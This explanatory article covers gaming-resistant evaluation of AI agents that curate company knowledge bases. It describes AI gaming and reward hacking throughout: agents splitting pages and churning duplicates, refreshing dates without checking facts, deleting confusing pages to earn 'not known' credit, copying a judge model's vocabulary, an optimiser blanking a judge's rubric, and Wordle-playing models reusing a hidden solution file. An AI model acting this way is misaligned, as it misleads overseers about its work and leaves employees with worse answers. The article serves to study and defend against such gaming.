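# Gaming-resistant evaluation of AI agents that curate knowledge bases

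## What curation agents do and how their scores go wrong

A knowledge base is a shared collection of documents that people in an organisation use to look things up, such as how to claim expenses or what to tell a customer whose refund is late. Companies have begun to use AI agents to maintain these collections. An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that can search, open and change files over many steps without a person directing each one. A curation agent is an AI agent that adds, edits, merges, links, tags or deletes documents in a knowledge base, called the store. The reader is the person or fixed AI model that uses the store to answer questions, and the reader's success measures the store's value.

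Anyone who runs a curation agent needs to know how well it works, if only to choose between two vendors or two sets of instructions. They usually rely on a score, but most scores that are easy to compute can rise while readers find less of what they need. Gaming-resistant evaluation is an attempt to measure curation agents in a way that makes it hard to raise the score without helping readers.

### Five kinds of edit

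*ByteRover* (2026) sets out five operations for an agent that maintains its own memory: add, update, merge, delete, and "upsert", which updates an entry if it exists and creates it if not. Each carries a written reason for the log. Links and tags matter more in a company store, where typical edits look like this:

- Add: three employees ask in chat how to reset a hardware security key, and the agent turns the IT team's replies into a new page.
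- Merge: head office and the Berlin office each have a page on parental leave, and the agent combines them into one.
- Link: the agent puts a link to the spending limits on the page about booking travel.
- Retag: the agent changes a page's label from "finance" to "procurement", so that people who filter by department can find it.
- Delete: the agent removes the instructions for a VPN program that the company dropped two years ago.

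Any of these can do harm. The merged leave page may lose the one sentence that applied only in Berlin. Ming, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval as Reasoning*, measured something close to this at Tencent, where they had an AI model compile source documents into linked pages and compared the result with seven other ways of answering questions. On questions that draw on four or more documents, the compiled wiki reached 55.4% accuracy, compared with 46.5% for the best of the other methods. On questions that a single document can answer, the wiki scored 76.0% and that same method scored 78.3%. Ming and colleagues attribute the lower score to compiled pages sometimes leaving out fine details. The wiki therefore did better on some questions and slightly worse on others, and a count of compiled pages would not have shown either difference.

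### Agent-maintained wikis in 2026

Much of the current practice goes back to *LLM Wiki*, a short note that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) published on 4 April. Most systems that connect a language model to documents search the raw files again for every question. Karpathy proposed that the model read each source once and work it into a lasting wiki. His design has three layers: raw sources, which the agent reads but never changes; the wiki, which the agent writes; and a file of rules for writing it. The agent ingests new sources (one source may affect 10 to 15 pages), answers queries, and periodically "lints" the wiki by checking for contradictions, outdated claims and orphans (pages that no other page links to). It can also save good answers as new pages. Karpathy mainly had personal use in mind but also listed a company version, drawing on chat threads, meeting transcripts and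 customer calls.

The idea spread fast. Nous Research has its own version, *Llm Wiki*, which its Hermes agent installs by default. *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) reviewed the code of several open-source versions in the weeks after the note appeared and judged them personal-grade prototypes, which was probably fair at the time.

Large companies have their own variants. Microsoft uses an agent in SharePoint, its document platform, to suggest tags, spot missing content, repair links and recommend pages for retirement, but people make the final decisions. Microsoft introduced the agent as Knowledge Agent and renamed it AI in SharePoint in March 2026, according to an update from Directions on Microsoft (2025). *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a pipeline at the software company SAP that turns lessons from programming work into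 question-and-answer entries. One agent writes the entries, another tags them, and a third looks for collisions with existing entries and adds links. By 22 July 2026, the pipeline had produced 1,144 entries with 7,863 links from 900 lessons contributed by selected teams.

That is nearly seven links per entry. Dhanyamraju and Raghav say that the figures describe scale and throughput, and that they are still evaluating whether the entries help anyone. One private user's experience supports their caution. R&D World's *Is Karpathy's viral LLM wiki helpful?* describes a wiki of roughly 760 pages that its owner found useful for some technical subjects. After a month, the owner estimated that it had taken about as much time as it saved.

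### Six common scores and their shortcuts

An organisation wants its readers to get correct answers quickly. Observing that directly is slow and expensive, so it measures a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the outcome it wants. Organisations commonly use six proxies for knowledge bases, and an agent can improve its score on each without helping readers.

The crudest score is the number of articles written. An agent can raise it by splitting one page into four, or by writing a new page for every question without checking whether an existing page answers it. Readers then have to look through more search results and get no new information.

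If an agent that both writes and removes pages is scored on how many duplicates it removes, it can raise its score by creating duplicates and then removing them. It can also merge pages that are similar but not duplicates, such as the leave rules of two countries. Some vendors include duplicates in a broader measure. Stonly (2026), which sells software for customer-service teams, offers a "Knowledge Health Score" alongside an audit for broken links, conflicts, duplicates and inconsistencies. Such a measure depends heavily on how it weights the defects. In one of the wikis that Ming and colleagues compiled, links to non-existent pages made up 63.8% of the errors their checks detected, malformed source references 20.5%, unsupported facts 5.8% and contradictions between pages 1.9%. If a health score counted every defect equally, an agent could clear 84% of these errors with simple scripts without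 correcting any false statements.

Freshness dates are even easier to improve, since changing a comma updates the date. Microsoft's *Improve your SharePoint site with AI in SharePoint* describes a tool that suggests retiring pages that nobody has viewed or edited for a set period. If someone reinstates a retired page, SharePoint treats it as modified and drops it from the suggestions. This is sensible for the tool's intended use as a to-do list for site owners, but it would work badly as a score because unticking one box makes an abandoned page count as maintained.

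Bulk linking raises link counts and lowers the share of orphan pages. A commenter under Karpathy's note reported in June 2026 that one automatic pass over a store of about 7,500 notes cut orphans from about 31% to 19%. The pass only added "hub" pages, which list the notes in an area, and left the existing notes unchanged. The hubs may well help someone browse, but the orphan share would have fallen by the same amount if nobody opened them.

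Readers sometimes ignore a structure altogether. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (Cochran, 2026) set out to measure how much money a smaller index would save on a 709-page wiki maintained by a language model. In a pilot, the AI reader never loaded the index. It guessed from the question where the right page was and opened it. In the main experiment, moving frequently changing material out of the index shrank it from about 150 to 132 kilobytes, but the average cost per answer rose slightly, from $0.76 to $0.81, for a reader free to choose its own route. Adding one-line page summaries and a search tool then brought the cost to about a third below the starting point, with answer quality roughly unchanged. The restructuring was worth doing, but index size was a poor measure of its benefit.

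Helpfulness votes at least come from readers. They favour pages that answer easy, popular questions in a confident tone, so an agent can collect votes by polishing those pages and neglecting the rest. The SAP system has a more careful version. It computes a trust score from 0 to 10 out of four ingredients: whether an entry has examples, whether it has caveats, how recent it is, and its votes. The vote term is

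B = (vR + mC) / (v + m),

where v is the number of votes, R the share that are upvotes, C the share to expect before any votes arrive, and m the weight of that expectation. With C = 0.6 and m = 10 (invented values), two upvotes out of two give 8/12, or 0.67, while 90 upvotes out of 100 give 96/110, or 0.87. The formula stops a couple of early votes from producing an extreme score. It offers no protection if readers upvote answers that sound right and are wrong. The other three ingredients are properties of the text or its date, so a curation agent could improve them by itself. Dhanyamraju and Raghav state that they have not calibrated the score against success on real tasks.

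The sixth proxy, questions resolved without a human, sounds most like the real outcome. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, counts a conversation as resolved if, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help (an "assumed resolution"). A curation agent could increase assumed resolutions by removing the support team's phone number from the pages where stuck readers would look for it. Intercom has some defences. Its standard report shows confirmed and assumed resolutions separately, and it deducts a resolution if the customer reopens the conversation, according to the forum post *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). The poster is asking about customers who give up on the chat and telephone instead, who may still count as successes.

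The rate also depends on which questions it counts. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* points out that resolving 85% of password resets is a different achievement from resolving 65% of everything customers ask.

Treating users' silence as success can do further damage if it also guides the agent's edits. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes a deployed support agent that reviews knowledge-base entries after seeing how a conversation continued. The agent is instructed to keep an entry if the later dialogue agrees with the answer or never returns to the question, so an entry that made someone give up would pass the review.

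### What happened to human teams with targets

Human-written knowledge bases had these problems long before AI agents began curating them. The Consortium for Service Innovation, a membership body for customer-support organisations, maintains a method called Knowledge-Centered Service (KCS), in which support staff write and improve articles as they solve customers' problems. Its guidance warns against activity targets. The Consortium's *Technique 7.2* reports that organisations told every worker to create five articles a week, or measured workers on how often they linked articles to cases. Staff may have met the goals, but they created invalid and duplicate articles, and the quality of the knowledge base suffered badly. *Technique 7.1* describes how staff with a goal of ten articles a month write articles in the last few days of the month, with contents such as "fixed customer problem". The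 Consortium considers these worse than wasted time because the useless articles stay in the knowledge base and damage it.

*Technique 7.2* also gives the example of two support workers, Hector and Kim, who both appear to excel on link rate, the share of closed cases to which a worker attached an article. A worker who closes ten cases, reusing six existing articles and writing two new ones, has a link rate of 80%, as does a worker who closes ten cases without ever searching and writes eight new articles.

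Kim is close to the second type. She mostly links articles she has just created and seldom improves other people's, and colleagues rarely use hers. On a quality checklist applied to a sample of articles, Hector scores 98% and Kim 75.3%, with a very high number of duplicates among Kim's. When reviewers check whether the linked articles fit the cases, Kim scores well below the required 90%. The Consortium concludes that her activity level is excellent but that the activity is corrupting the knowledge base.

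Before the checklist results come in, it adds the caveat that Kim might be supporting a new product. She would then have little to reuse and a lot to write, and her profile could represent a very good contribution. The duplicates are evidence against that explanation, but the activity figures alone could not have shown whether it was correct.

The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Practice 7* bases its account of the harm from activity goals on its members' experience, not on a controlled study that randomly assigned targets to teams, and Hector and Kim are a teaching example. It therefore doesn't estimate how large the damage is or how often it occurs. It does describe a believable mechanism that seems likely to carry over to AI agents, perhaps in a stronger form, because an agent can write hundreds of empty articles overnight while a person has to write each one by hand.

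### Goodhart's law and optimisation pressure

Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Consortium's version is that setting a goal for an activity will "destroy the value of the measure as an indicator of behavior".

If people edit a knowledge base only when facts change, a recent freshness date is decent evidence that a page is correct. Now suppose an agent earns credit for each page it refreshes, and checking a page against its sources takes twenty times as much computing as rewording a sentence. With the same amount of computing, the agent can earn twenty times as much credit by rewording pages as by checking them. Once it maximizes credit, a recent date is no longer evidence that a page is correct.

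How quickly this happens depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly and how often the agent, or whoever tunes it, changes in response to a score. A manager who glances at a chart once a quarter exerts very little pressure. A developer who tries ten sets of instructions every week and keeps the highest scorer exerts much more, and training that adjusts the model after every batch of edits exerts more still. A proxy that is good enough for the quarterly chart may therefore be worthless for training. No one has to intend to cheat, because if two of the ten sets of instructions happen to make the agent reword pages needlessly, those two will tend to win.

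The natural response to a gamed metric is to add another, and the Consortium recommends at least three perspectives on a worker: trends in activity, results against goals, and article quality. That works when a manager who knows the worker's role looks at all three and then talks with the worker about how they solve problems. It works less well when someone adds the three together and rewards the total. Suppose a company rewards new articles and finds its knowledge base filling with duplicates. It subtracts points for duplicates, so the agent rewords its copies and the duplicate detector misses them. It then adds points for citations from other pages, and the agent's pages start to cite one another. An agent rewarded on a combined score works on whichever part is easiest to raise, and each new part gives it another option.

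Extra metrics help, because a shortcut that satisfies five measures is harder to find than one that satisfies a single measure. But they help less when the people being measured can see them. The Consortium warns that staff who can see an activity figure may set themselves a goal on it even when their managers set none, and that if a coach talks to Kim about "fixing her numbers", she can do so and the numbers become useless. A developer with a dashboard is in much the same position. The number of metrics matters less than whether any of them is hard to fake and whether the agent and its developers can see it.

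The Consortium has a rough test for whether a measure counts activity or reflects an outcome. Measures that are easy to take and easy to manipulate probably count activity, while those that are hard to take and hard to manipulate probably reflect outcomes. Measures based on articles, duplicates, dates and links clearly fail this test. Votes and resolutions fall somewhere in between, and how far they can be trusted depends on details such as how silence is counted.

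### An example company and five designs

The example company, an invented firm, has a store of 20,000 documents. Each week its curation agent makes 1,000 edits and its employees ask the store 5,000 questions. At that rate the agent could edit every document once in 20 weeks. If it changed only the dates, the whole store would then look less than five months old, even though no facts had been corrected. Employees ask only one question a week for every four documents, and real questions concentrate on a few popular pages. Many of the week's edits will therefore be to pages that no reader needs until much later, if ever, so the company cannot simply wait for readers to complain about bad edits.

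Five evaluation designs try to get closer to what readers gain:

- Comparison with an uncurated baseline measures how well readers do with the curated store and with a version, or a part, that the agent has not touched.
- A hidden audit set is a collection of questions or checks that the company keeps from the agent and its developers and uses only for evaluation.
- Expert review of random samples has people who know the subject judge edits drawn by chance, so that the agent cannot choose which of its work they see.
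- Rotating or withheld metrics change which measures count, or keep some of them out of sight, so that neither the agent nor its developers can aim at a fixed target.
- Planted test material puts known errors and test documents into a store on purpose, to see whether the agent finds and repairs the faults and leaves sound pages alone.

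## Deciding what to measure and how scores reach the agent

Before choosing among these designs, a company should write down the outcome it wants, stated as something a reader does with the knowledge base. It should also list the ways a score could end up changing the agent, since these determine how much optimisation pressure the measure has to withstand.

### Stating the outcome

In *Training a Knowledge Base*, Pan and Yu (2026) define a store's quality entirely by how well a reader performs when using it. The reader is a fixed AI model that can search, open documents and answer, with at most 15 actions per question. They average the accuracy of its answers and the number of actions it takes over a set of questions. Accuracy means F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Curation succeeds if the reader needs fewer actions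 and accuracy drops by no more than 0.03.

The definition ignores how the pages look because appearance can be misleading. In an early trial, an agent made an already organised store five times larger. Each edit looked constructive, but the reader's accuracy fell by 17 F1 points.

Accuracy and effort should be measured together because each is easy to game alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scorer that, for one day, let an agent earn a perfect 1.0 by returning an entire code repository, which was bound to include the relevant files.

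A curation agent could do the equivalent by copying everything about travel onto one enormous page. Measuring effort alone fails in the opposite way. Pan and Yu point out that a reader who finds an index page stops searching, so if the index lists only nine of 14 items, the reader quickly and confidently arrives at the wrong count.

Plain accuracy also gives a wrong answer the same score as an admission of ignorance. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores knowledge-base assistants by giving 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for "not known". A reader who is right with probability p expects p − 4(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. Suppose readers of one store get 75 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, while readers of another get 70 right, 10 wrong and answer "not known" to 20. The first store has higher accuracy, 75% to 70%, but under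 the paper's rule it scores −25 points and the second scores 30.

The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on how much harm the mistake would do. With a penalty of k, answering raises the expected score only when the agent's confidence is above k/(k + 1). A company might therefore choose a penalty of 1 for questions about canteen opening hours (a threshold of 50%) and 20 for questions about dismissal procedures (about 95%).

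"Not known" replies need their own measure, because a reader who always declines never gives a wrong answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test about the video game *Minecraft*, has 700 answerable questions and 300 unanswerable ones. It reports how often a system attempts the answerable questions and how often it declines the unanswerable ones, so a system that always declines scores 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second. Scores depend heavily on how declining is defined. Under a strict rule, the model Command A declined 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen3.5 only 35.1%, mainly because Qwen3.5 tended to deny the question's premise instead. A company therefore has to decide in advance whether "we have no such policy" counts as "not known".

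Evaluators should use the original documents, as they were before the agent edited them, to decide which questions are answerable. If they use the current knowledge base instead, an agent can raise its score by deleting a confusing page, because readers who would have answered wrongly now reply "not known" and are marked correct.

These averages also depend on which questions they include. Pan and Yu trained their agent on 100 questions and then tested the store on four groups of 34. Accuracy rose by 0.294 on questions from the training set. The new questions each named two keys, such as people or places. Accuracy on them rose by 0.176 if training had covered both keys and by 0.059 if it had covered one. If training had covered neither, accuracy fell by 0.029, which could easily be chance in so small a group. Testing only on training questions would therefore have overstated the gain on new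 ones.

Rarely needed documents are the hardest to protect. Employees at the example company ask 260,000 questions a year. Suppose two of them concern the procedure for reporting a data breach, and that failing to find it costs €100,000 each time. Deleting that page would then have an expected loss of €200,000 a year, whereas wasting €5 of someone's time on each of 5,000 travel questions would lose €25,000. Yet a random sample of 500 questions has only about a 0.4% chance of including either breach question, and one wrong answer would barely change the average score.

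The company can ask each department to list the documents whose loss would be expensive, even if people rarely open them, and to write a question for each. At 15 minutes per document, 300 documents would take 75 hours. The company should report the results on these questions separately so that gains on popular pages cannot offset a loss here. Its outcome statement might read: on the questions employees ask next quarter, readers get at least as many correct answers as from an uncurated baseline, in less time and with no more costly mistakes, and they can still answer all 300 critical questions.

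### Five routes from a score to the agent

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways of optimising a language model: changing its internal weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising the instructions or memory it works from. All three can favour behaviour that exploits a scorer's mistakes. Wahi also uses small constructed examples to show that the three have no fixed order of danger, because even a small change can lead the model to exploit a scorer's error that lies close to what the model already does.

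**Training reward** is the most direct route. Ming, Li and Que (2026), in *WikiLoop*, train an agent to edit a wiki by testing a fixed AI reader before and after each edit. Leaving aside a cap on extreme values, the reward is

reward = gain on affected questions − g × loss on guard questions − cost of edit size − structural penalties.

The affected questions, up to three per edit, are those the edit should help answer. The two guard questions concern other pages, and g sets how heavily a loss on them counts. Gains and losses combine correctness, the evidence found and the reader's effort. If g is set to 1 for illustration, an edit that gains 0.20 on affected questions and loses 0.15 on guard questions earns 0.05 before the remaining deductions. An edit that changes nothing earns 0.

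This is much closer to the real outcome than a page count. But it uses at most five questions per edit, so an agent could damage the data-breach page without penalty unless one of the five depended on that page. Ming and colleagues used evidence other than the reward to judge success. They kept the final test questions out of training and checked that the edits also helped a separately trained reader.

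**Choosing among versions** applies pressure even if the agent never sees a score. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts (sets of instructions for the agent) on 100 questions each, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. Each result then has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The best of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the team should expect its winner to score about 87.5%. If all the prompts are tested on the same questions, some of the chance error is common to all of them and doesn't affect which one wins. If half of the variance is common, the expected inflation falls from 7.5 points to 5.3.

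*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better. In a study whose design was fixed beforehand, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unused items by 13 to 20 points when the system selected on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts, on sorting bank customers' queries. GEPA's scores on 16 items implied a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The tasks were classification and school mathematics, so the size of the effect may differ for curation, but the statistical mechanism is the same.

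Testing on new questions can show that a prompt scored well by luck, but not that it exploits a flaw in the scoring. If one of the 20 prompts makes the agent delete confusing pages, and the score rewards the resulting "not known" replies, that prompt will do just as well on new questions. The team would have to correct the outcome measure.

**Developers editing prompts** repeat this selection week after week. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a run in which the only accepted edit raised the selection score by 0.8 points but lowered the test score by 6.2. In another run, a 6.0-point gain on mathematics problems mostly carried over to the test, where the score rose by 4.4 points.

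*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example from an early prototype. An AI optimiser revising the instructions for a judge model, which rated code from 1 to 5, replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings and the software filled in a default of 3. The average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system kept the broken prompt. In another case, a wrong reference label led an optimiser to delete correct compliance rules. A human developer who kept whichever version scored best without reading the outputs could have made the same choices.

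**The agent's own memory** can carry a shortcut from one task to the next. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had AI models play ten games of Wordle in a row, keeping their memory between games, and hid the solution in a file the models could open. Three models sometimes found and used the file, and once they had, they almost always used it again, without any retraining. Two others never used it in this set-up.

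A curation agent's memory may include its notes, its edit log and the knowledge base itself. If the company files its monthly evaluation report in the knowledge base, the agent can read which edits scored well, so the company should keep those reports where the agent can't access them.

**Vendors competing for a contract** can select their best results before the customer sees any. A vendor might try 50 configurations on sample questions and bring only the best to the trial. When the customer then picks the best of, say, five vendors, luck inflates the winning score further. If the customer tells a losing vendor which questions it failed, the vendor can use them to train for next year's trial. Published comparisons are a weak substitute for a trial. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that every vendor of AI code-review tools that publishes a benchmark ranks first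 on its own.

For each route, the company should record who sees which results, in how much detail, and how many decisions follow from them. It will need these records to estimate leaked bits, which are the total information that released audit results have given to whoever is optimising the agent.

### Manipulation invariance

Some scores change when only the wording has changed. In one of the production systems that Wahi describes, a prompt edit that copied a judge model's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

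*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) calls the missing property manipulation invariance. In the paper's online safety setting, a regulator scores each item a platform recommends from 0 to 1 for apparent harm and limits the average. The platform can keep recommending the same harmful material but choose captions or paraphrases that a classifier scores lower. Burnat and Davidson group items with the same meaning into classes. A metric is manipulation invariant if it depends only on the share of recommendations going to each class, not on which variants the platform picks. Any metric that scores variants directly fails if two variants in the same class have different scores.

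The repair gives every variant the highest harm score in its class. In the main example, the average harm score is limited to 0.20, and every harmful item scores at least 0.85 after the repair. Harmful items can therefore make up at most 0.20/0.85 = 0.235 of recommendations. Without the repair, the lowest-scoring harmful variant scores 0.10, and the same calculation gives 0.20/0.10 = 2.0, so even recommending only harmful items could satisfy the limit. Using the class average instead of the highest score gives a ceiling of 0.421.

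Burnat and Davidson then calculated what a platform would do if it maximised its own benefit within the limit. All of its recommendations were harmful under the original metric, compared with 7.4% under the repaired one. These tests used an invented catalogue of ten items, and further tests also used invented scores. They illustrate the logic but are not evidence of how well the repair would work on a real platform or in a company's store.

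Suppose a curation agent splits one article on travel expenses into five without changing any facts. The store gains four articles and five fresh dates, and if each new page links to the other four, it gains 20 links. The average quality score can rise too. If a judge model gave the original article 0.6, then gives the four easy parts 0.9 each and the difficult part 0.2, the average for this material rises from 0.6 to 0.76.

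Evaluators can adapt the repair by treating the original article and its five parts as one class. The class counts as one article, its date is when someone last checked the facts, and links between its members add nothing to the score. Burnat and Davidson use the highest score in a class only because their score measures harm. For quality, the cautious choice is the lowest rating in the class, so that splitting the article cannot raise its rating.

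However, it can also lower the rating, in this case from 0.6 to 0.2. Burnat and Davidson avoid that by assuming that the auditor knows all the variants in advance, but nobody can know them when an agent writes new text every day. They also warn that grouping items through a chain of near-equivalents may join some whose meanings differ, as might happen with the leave rules of two countries. And if the judge model rates an outdated policy highly in every wording, taking the lowest rating won't help.

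A more basic limit is that curation agents are often meant to repackage existing facts. Pan and Yu's agent added 1,913 links and 287 pages, mostly indexes to facts already in the store, and readers did much better on the questions the agent had trained on. A measure unaffected by any repackaging would give that agent no credit. It therefore makes sense to require that repackaging not change measures of the pages, such as counts, dates and quality ratings, but to let it change readers' results.

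A company can test whether an agent could exploit a score before adopting it. The company makes four altered versions of each of 50 articles: one reworded, one split into five, one merged with a neighbouring article and one with a new date. Someone then checks that the facts are unchanged, which takes about 33 hours at ten minutes a version. If a page measure rises by more than it varies between repeated runs, but readers do no better, an agent can exploit that measure.

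### Whether readers' behaviour is a safer signal

How people use an answer seems harder to fake than how a page looks. Zhang and colleagues built CodeReviewBench on this idea to evaluate AI tools that comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A comment counts as useful if the developer later makes a change that addresses it. An AI judge has applied this test to more than 500,000 pull requests, covering 18 tools.

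The signal has some validity. Experts rated a sample of comments without knowing how the developers had responded, and across 11 tools their ratings correlated with the behavioural score at 0.69, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The signal is also noisy, because more than half of the pull requests showed no human activity after the tool's review, which could mean that the comments were useless or that nobody read them. The default filters discard almost 60% of the data, largely for this reason. The paper discloses that most of its authors work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and that two work for vendors whose tools the benchmark ranks.

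Zhang and colleagues list five ways to game their own benchmark. Each has a counterpart in curation:

| Way to game the benchmark | Main defences | Counterpart for a curation agent or its vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the tool where developers accept almost everything | A cap of 50 pull requests per author, project and tool | Curate mainly for departments with easy questions |
| Write comments that the AI judge readily matches to later changes | Checks by human experts and a second judging method | Write pages in the judge model's favourite vocabulary |
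| Flood developers with trivial suggestions | Ignored suggestions lower the score | Add many small pages on things people already know |
| Set up projects that ignore a competitor's comments | The same cap, and an optional filter for team projects | Ask a rival's store questions during a trial and abandon them |
| Improve during known measurement periods, then revert | Continuous measurement and detection of sudden shifts | Take more care in the month before the contract renewal |

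The benchmark's main protection is that a cheat would have to change how thousands of independent developers behave. A curation agent could change behaviour more easily, because it writes the pages that all the employees read. Developers can also often tell whether a comment about their own code is right, whereas an employee looks up the expenses limit because they don't know it. If the page is wrong, they will probably follow it anyway, and a behavioural score would count that as a success.

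Behaviour also reveals little about what is missing. Zhang and colleagues compared their rankings with rankings based on 50 pull requests in which experts had listed the issues. The two agreed fairly well on which tools made useful comments (a correlation of 0.69), but the correlation was −0.05 on a combined score that also counts missed issues. In a knowledge base, the equivalent of a missed issue is a deleted page that nobody has looked for yet.

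Behaviour works better as an alarm. Zhang and colleagues found eight sudden shifts in the tools' daily scores. For the five shifts with before-and-after results on the expert-labelled set, both measures moved in the same direction. The example company could watch how often employees ask the same question again within a week, and inspect a department's recent edits when that rate jumps. It should keep the rate out of the agent's reward, since an agent could lower it by making people give up asking.

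## Comparing the curated store with an uncurated one

Suppose readers at the example company find the correct answer to 79% of their questions. The curation agent may have helped, or readers might have done just as well without it. To find out, the company has to test the curated store and an uncurated baseline in the same way.

### Changing only the store

The simplest comparison uses an AI reader and a frozen copy of the store:

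1. Save a complete copy of the store before the agent starts, including labels and links, and let nobody edit it.
2. Collect questions that employees really asked, and have people who know the subject write a reference answer to each from the original sources.
3. Choose one AI reader and fix its version, its instructions and the number of searches it may make per question.
4. Build a search index for each store with the same software and settings.
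5. Put every question to the reader once with each store, in random order and in a fresh session each time.
6. Hide which store each answer came from, grade the answers against the references, and compare the two grades question by question.

Cochran's wiki experiment is a good example to follow. Cochran froze four versions of the wiki and used a script to check that the page text was identical in all of them, so only the routes to the pages differed. The same model answered the same 40 questions with each version, and a judge model from another developer graded the answers without being told which version had been used. A company can't require identical text, because changing the text is part of the curation agent's job, but it can copy most of the other precautions.

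*Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026) compares a compiled wiki with ordinary search over the same course materials, and allows the reader the same amount of text in both conditions. Without this limit, the reader might receive the whole wiki but only a few passages of the raw materials, and the result would largely reflect how much it had read.

The baseline also needs a working search system. In an early version of Pan and Yu's test environment, search returned only titles, and the reader's accuracy fell to zero. An agent that only worked around the broken search would have seemed excellent at curation.

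Test questions should not come from the agent's own edits. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (2026) tests a wiki of financial news partly on questions that a model writes from facts the system has just added. Such questions can test whether a reader finds the additions, but not whether anyone needed them.

*Streaming Knowledge Compilation* also gives reason for caution about grading. The small model that wrote the answers also rated them from 1 to 5. On questions about recent events, answers written without a wiki averaged 3.97, answers from a wiki that nobody had updated averaged 3.83, and answers from a wiki holding the most important new facts averaged 3.45. The paper attributes this to the judge scoring fluent, confident answers above specific facts that it could not verify. On questions about recent changes to Wikipedia, the order reversed. Answers written without a wiki averaged 3.80,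 and answers from the best wikis averaged 4.74.

A person should regrade a sample of the judge's marks, even when the judge has reference answers. The judge had them throughout, but when Cochran regraded a sample, agreement was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the planned minimum of 0.60. Most of the disagreement concerned citations and padding. On correctness, Cochran and the judge gave the same mark 85% of the time, although the agreement statistic was low there too because nearly all the marks were high. A company will probably get more reliable results by grading whether an answer is right than by grading how well it reads.

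### How one embedding model reversed a result

*MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) shows how easy it is to credit the wrong component in a comparison. Wang tested Mem0, a system that uses a language model to extract facts from past conversations and store them. On 88 questions about long conversation histories, Mem0 answered 72.7% correctly, while plain search over the unedited conversations answered 61.4% correctly. The 11-point difference appears to favor curated memory.

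The plain search used MiniLM, a small embedding model. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers so that software can find passages close in meaning to a question. Wang replaced MiniLM with a larger embedding model from OpenAI and changed nothing else. Plain search then answered 73.9% of questions correctly, and Mem0, which had been ahead, trailed it by 1.2 points.

That loss is one question out of 88, so it does not show that Mem0 is worse. Mem0 also used a slightly different OpenAI embedding model, and Wang left out 12 runs in which Mem0 had failed, which may have raised its score. But the original 11-point gain can't count as evidence for Mem0's way of storing facts. Processing each conversation history with Mem0 also took more than 1,000 model calls and cost about 50 times as much as preparing plain search.

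A vendor could easily create the same confusion by installing a new search tool along with its curation agent. The company should then test the old and the new search, each with both the frozen and the curated store. If the frozen store does as well as the curated one with the new search, the company needs only the search tool.

The choice of reader can change the result too. Wang gave three models either search results or the entire conversation history. Compared with search results, the entire history raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 14 points, lowered Claude Sonnet's by 31 and made little difference to GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may handle long histories better, but repeating a comparison with a reader from a second developer is still worthwhile. This matters most when the curation agent and the first reader run on the same model, since the agent may write in a way that suits that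 model.

### A paired comparison at the example company

The example company draws 800 questions at random from those its employees asked last month. Its AI reader answers 600 correctly with the frozen copy (75%) and 632 with the curated store (79%). Question by question, the results are:

| | Curated store right | Curated store wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy right | 552 | 48 |
| Frozen copy wrong | 80 | 120 |

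McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, excludes the 672 questions on which the stores tie. If curation made no difference, the other 128 should split about evenly, but they split 80 to 48. The test statistic is (80 − 48)² / (80 + 48) = 8.0. By chance, it would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 8.0 about 0.5% of the time. The estimated gain is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 6.8.

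To plan the number of questions, the company can use the approximation

n = 7.85 × q / d²,

where d is the gain it wants to be able to detect and q is the share of questions on which it expects the stores to differ. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. With q = 0.16 and d = 0.04, n is 785. If the company used different questions for each store, it would need about 1,730 per store, because one set might happen to be easier than the other. Small gains are expensive to detect even with pairing: a 2-point gain would take 3,140 questions.

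At ten minutes each, 800 reference answers take 133 hours. The reader has to produce 1,600 answers, which would cost roughly $800 to $1,200 at the prices Cochran paid. The company must keep the questions from the agent and its developers, and it can't reuse them indefinitely.

The company needs more questions for two reasons. AI readers sometimes answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so the company should test the frozen copy twice and count the answers that change between right and wrong. If 60 change, nearly half of the 128 differences may be noise. Readers also tend to get questions about the same page right or wrong together. If the questions come in groups of four with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the company needs 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many, or about 1,260.

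Somebody should read the 48 answers that were right with the frozen copy and wrong with the curated store. At five minutes each, this takes four hours, and it may show that one bad merge caused a dozen of the errors. The company should also test both stores on its 300 critical questions and investigate every question on which the curated store does worse.

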